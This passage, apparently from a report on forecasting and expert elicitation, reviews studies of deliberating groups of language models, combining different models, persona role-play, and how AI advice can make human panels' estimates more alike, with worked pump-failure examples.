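People often use that metaphor too, and neither study compared the models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared the two on creative tasks and found that models' answers were much more alike than people's. An organizer who asks five models what could go wrong with the pumps should therefore expect a lot of repetition, and count the distinct causes rather than the answers.

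### When models read one another's forecasts

Human panels usually improve between rounds. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, published in December 2025, Schneider and Schramm tested whether groups of models do too. They used all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from one season of Metaculus's bot tournament and three models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each group had either one of each model or three copies of the same one.

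Each member first gave a forecast with reasons, then reviewed the other two members' forecasts and reasons and gave a final forecast. The group's answer was the median of the final forecasts. Schneider and Schramm also varied how they distributed the background information, which a model had condensed from comments on Metaculus. In some groups every member got all of it, and in others each member got a different third.

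They measured accuracy by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.69.

| Group | Information | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
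| Three copies | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Groups of different models that shared information improved by 4 percent, the only statistically significant change. This is weaker evidence than the p-value of 0.017 suggests, because there were four comparisons and a strict correction would raise it to 0.068. But the contrast between mixed groups and groups of copies is more convincing than either result alone. With shared information, mixed groups improved by 0.020 and groups of copies got worse by 0.020, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures.

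The copies' decline in accuracy came almost entirely from Gemini, whose log loss rose from 0.651 to 0.703 with shared information. GPT-5 and Claude barely changed. Gemini also had the worst initial scores, although each model's copies answered a different third of the questions. The mixed groups may have improved because their weakest member followed the two better ones. That would still be useful, but it would not show that all three models learned from one another.

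The experiment also couldn't test the main reason for letting human panelists talk, which is that they know different things. Schneider and Schramm expected groups with split information to gain the most. But the background information didn't measurably improve even the first forecasts, so the groups had little useful information to pool.

Mixing the models helped about as much as the exchange did. With shared information, the mixed groups' log loss was already 0.024 lower than the copies' before the exchange. An organizer can get that gain without a second round by taking the median of three different models' forecasts.

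In the Fermi experiment, five copies of each model saw one another's answers and revised their own twice, after which the spread of their answers had fallen by 93 percent. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on half or more of the questions. The error they shared didn't change. In a second set of runs, copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much and did not converge. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore attribute the convergence to the exchange and the small gain in accuracy to the extra attempts.

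A faulty program misread some answers before showing them to other copies, but excluding the affected teams didn't change these results. The fault did make the experiment's results for discussions between different models unusable, so Schneider and Schramm's study is the better test of mixed groups.

### Which models are worth combining?

The next most accurate model may not be the best addition to a panel. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from an open model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

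Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the panel's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two make such similar forecasts that one can replace the other.

The exact numbers deserve little trust because Aitchison and colleagues chose the winning team on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They also work for the forecasting company Mantic, and one of the two most valuable models was their own. But the general result matches Metaculus's experience with teams of bots, which stopped improving after the first few members were added.

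Two other studies found that a mixture can be worse than its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none significantly beat a team made up only of the most accurate one. The members' average accuracy predicted a five-model team's error almost perfectly, while the correlation of their errors made hardly any difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The paper's explanation is that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

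These results are compatible. Aitchison and colleagues' models were about equally accurate, so differences in their errors decided which team was best. In the Fermi study the models differed a lot in accuracy, and adding a weak one hurt the team's accuracy more than its variety helped. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the five models closest in accuracy, the mixed team's error was 6.6 percent lower than the average error of the five single-model teams. An organizer can use seed questions to check whether the available models are close enough in accuracy to be worth mixing.

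### What does role-play add?

In *Scalable Delphi*, changing the persona moved first-round estimates only half as much as changing the base model, although personas are the easiest way to make a panel look varied.

In Microsoft's medical system, the best-known simulated panel, one model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third acts as devil's advocate, the fourth watches costs and the fifth checks for mistakes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested the system on 304 difficult published cases, in which it had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

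With OpenAI's o3 as the base model, the panel was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 78.6 percent for o3 with a short, plain prompt. The difference, about ten cases, was not statistically significant, but the panel cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. Most weaker models became significantly more accurate with the panel.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons in the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

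Role-play may not explain this apparent success, because the plain prompt didn't tell o3 to keep a ranked list, look for contrary evidence or compare costs. The same instructions without the five doctors might have worked equally well, but the main comparisons don't include that version. In a newer study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system was right on 83 percent of complex cases, compared with 36 percent for general physicians. Because that study compared the system with people, it doesn't show what the personas add. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the results depended heavily on the base model, and the system's gains in emergency cases were limited.

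Two experiments changed the prompt and kept the models fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team a different method for breaking down a Fermi question. Error fell by 4.6 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

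Similarly, in research on people that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite, averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging different people's guesses. Averaging one person's guesses helps more if the person starts again from a different premise. Assigning simulated panelists different methods or evidence is probably better than assigning them different job titles.

### When everyone listens to the same model

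A human panel can lose variety without any model joining it, if its members all consult one. An exact formula shows why this matters. For any set of estimates,

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates,

where the group's estimate is the plain average. The formula comes from 1990s research on neural networks by Krogh and Vedelsby, and Aitchison and colleagues use it to explain why mixed teams of models do well. A group can beat its typical member only to the extent that its members disagree.

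Suppose 40 of the water utility's pumps will fail, and five panelists first guess 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. A model then suggests 50, and each panelist moves their guess halfway toward 50.

| | First estimates | After the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 |
| Group average | 40 | 45 |
| Average individual squared error | 200 | 75 |
| Variance of the estimates | 200 | 50 |
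| Group's squared error | 0 | 25 |

The group's average was exactly right before the advice and is now off by five pumps, even though three of the five panelists are closer to the truth and only one is further away. The average got worse because all the panelists took on an error from the model, which doesn't cancel out as their first errors did. Most studies of AI advice measure individual accuracy, and by that measure the advice would be a clear success.

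The example is extreme, because a real panel's average is rarely perfect, but the conflict remains when errors are random. Suppose five panelists and a model are equally accurate, with independent errors. Each panelist's own estimate improves most if they move it halfway to the model's, which halves the variance of their error. But if all five do this, the error variance of the panel's average rises by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 times a single panelist's original variance. That average is most accurate if each panelist moves only a sixth of the way, which gives the five panelists and the model equal weight.

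Panelists who sensibly follow good advice can therefore give a model three times the influence it should have. This is another reason to collect private estimates first and have the organizers combine them.

### Have people's estimates become more alike?

Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this problem in a large forecasting trial that gave some people a good assistant and others a deliberately biased one. They expected the assistants to make the groups' combined forecasts worse by pulling everyone toward similar numbers. To check, they measured the error of each group's median forecast.

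Over all six questions, the median's error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore found no sign of harm in their planned analysis. But this pattern again depends on the bitcoin question, which many participants misunderstood.

| Error on the other five questions | Control group | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
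|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

As in the pump example, individuals with the biased assistant were more accurate than the control group, but their median was almost twice as far off. The good assistant improved individual forecasts without making the median worse. The researchers remain undecided about the overall effect. Their test measured the accuracy of the medians, not how varied the forecasts were. The less accurate median with the biased assistant is what one would expect from a shared error, but it doesn't directly show that people's estimates moved closer together.

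Spiro looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for the shift toward the truth, the models had no clear influence (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models studied, so they had little reason to follow the models.

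The variance of the crowd's forecasts didn't fall either, but Spiro compared only one combined forecast per question, so we can't tell from this whether individual forecasters agreed more than before.

Models and people may also share mistakes without any contact. Across five subject areas, the models' tendency to overestimate or underestimate had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. In technology, both overestimated the probability of events by about 25 percentage points. Five areas are too few to be sure of the match, but it is plausible because models learn from what people write. If the match is real, a model's agreement with the panel is weaker confirmation than an outsider's would be.

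### Stories, ideas and survey answers

The best-known evidence that AI makes people's work more alike comes from writing. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), some people got ideas from a language model before writing a very short story. The ideas improved the stories, especially those of less creative writers, but also made them more similar to one another. Schaeffer and colleagues list four later studies that raise the same concern.

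As in the pump example, each person gains but the collection loses variety. Sameness is a loss in itself for stories, which have no correct answer, but for estimates that depends on whether people converge on the right number. The writing studies are more relevant to the early part of an elicitation, when panelists list hazards or possible causes. If they all ask a chatbot for ideas first, the panel may miss a cause that one of them would have thought of alone.

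Organizers may not know that panelists are using language models. Schaeffer and colleagues used a crowdsourcing service to collect human answers to three of their requests, but dropped the data because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. Paid online workers have more reason to do this than experts who care about the question. But an expert with fifty estimates to complete might still be tempted, and organizers of a remote Delphi panel have few ways to notice.

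Private first estimates no longer guarantee independence in that case. Organizers could ask panelists to finish the first round without using a model. They could also put the same questions to popular chatbots and check whether the panel's answers cluster around the chatbots' answers.

Separate panels can also become more alike. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have got none. Some agreement is desirable, because good employers would all turn down an unqualified applicant. But a regulator who commissions a second panel to check the first learns little if both relied on the same model.

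### When losing variety does no harm

Variety is useful only if it makes errors cancel. Adding random noise to everyone's estimate raises the variance, but it raises the average individual error at least as much, so the group gains nothing. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw this when they increased the randomness of four models' answers. The answers became more than four times as spread out, but the teams' error changed by at most about 1 percent.

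Losing variety that comes from misreading the question does not harm a panel. In the pump example from the first section, Dogwood's estimate of 200 came largely from such a misreading, and the panel was better off without it. Convergence is also harmless when panelists have learned a fact they can check, such as a finding in an inspection report, since everyone should then move in the same direction.

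Following a model can also be harmless if its error is small enough or offsets the group's. If the five guesses and the advice are the same as before but 50 pumps fail, the variance of the estimates still falls from 200 to 50, and the group's squared error also falls, from 100 to 25. When everyone moves halfway, any suggestion between 40 and 80 reduces the group's error, because the group's original average of 40 was too low.

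A panel of amateurs forecasting next month's events should probably follow a good model closely, even if they all end up with nearly the same number. Doing so is riskier for experts whose errors already cancel out. Organizers can find out which case applies by using seed questions to compare the accuracy of the group's average, not of individual panelists, before and after the advice.

Decision-makers often treat disagreement among experts as a sign of how uncertain the answer is, so even harmless convergence can mislead them. In both versions of the pump example, the range shrinks from 40 pumps to 20, although the panelists have learned only one model's estimate. Publishing the range of the first estimates next to the final average would keep readers from mistaking the narrower range for greater certainty.
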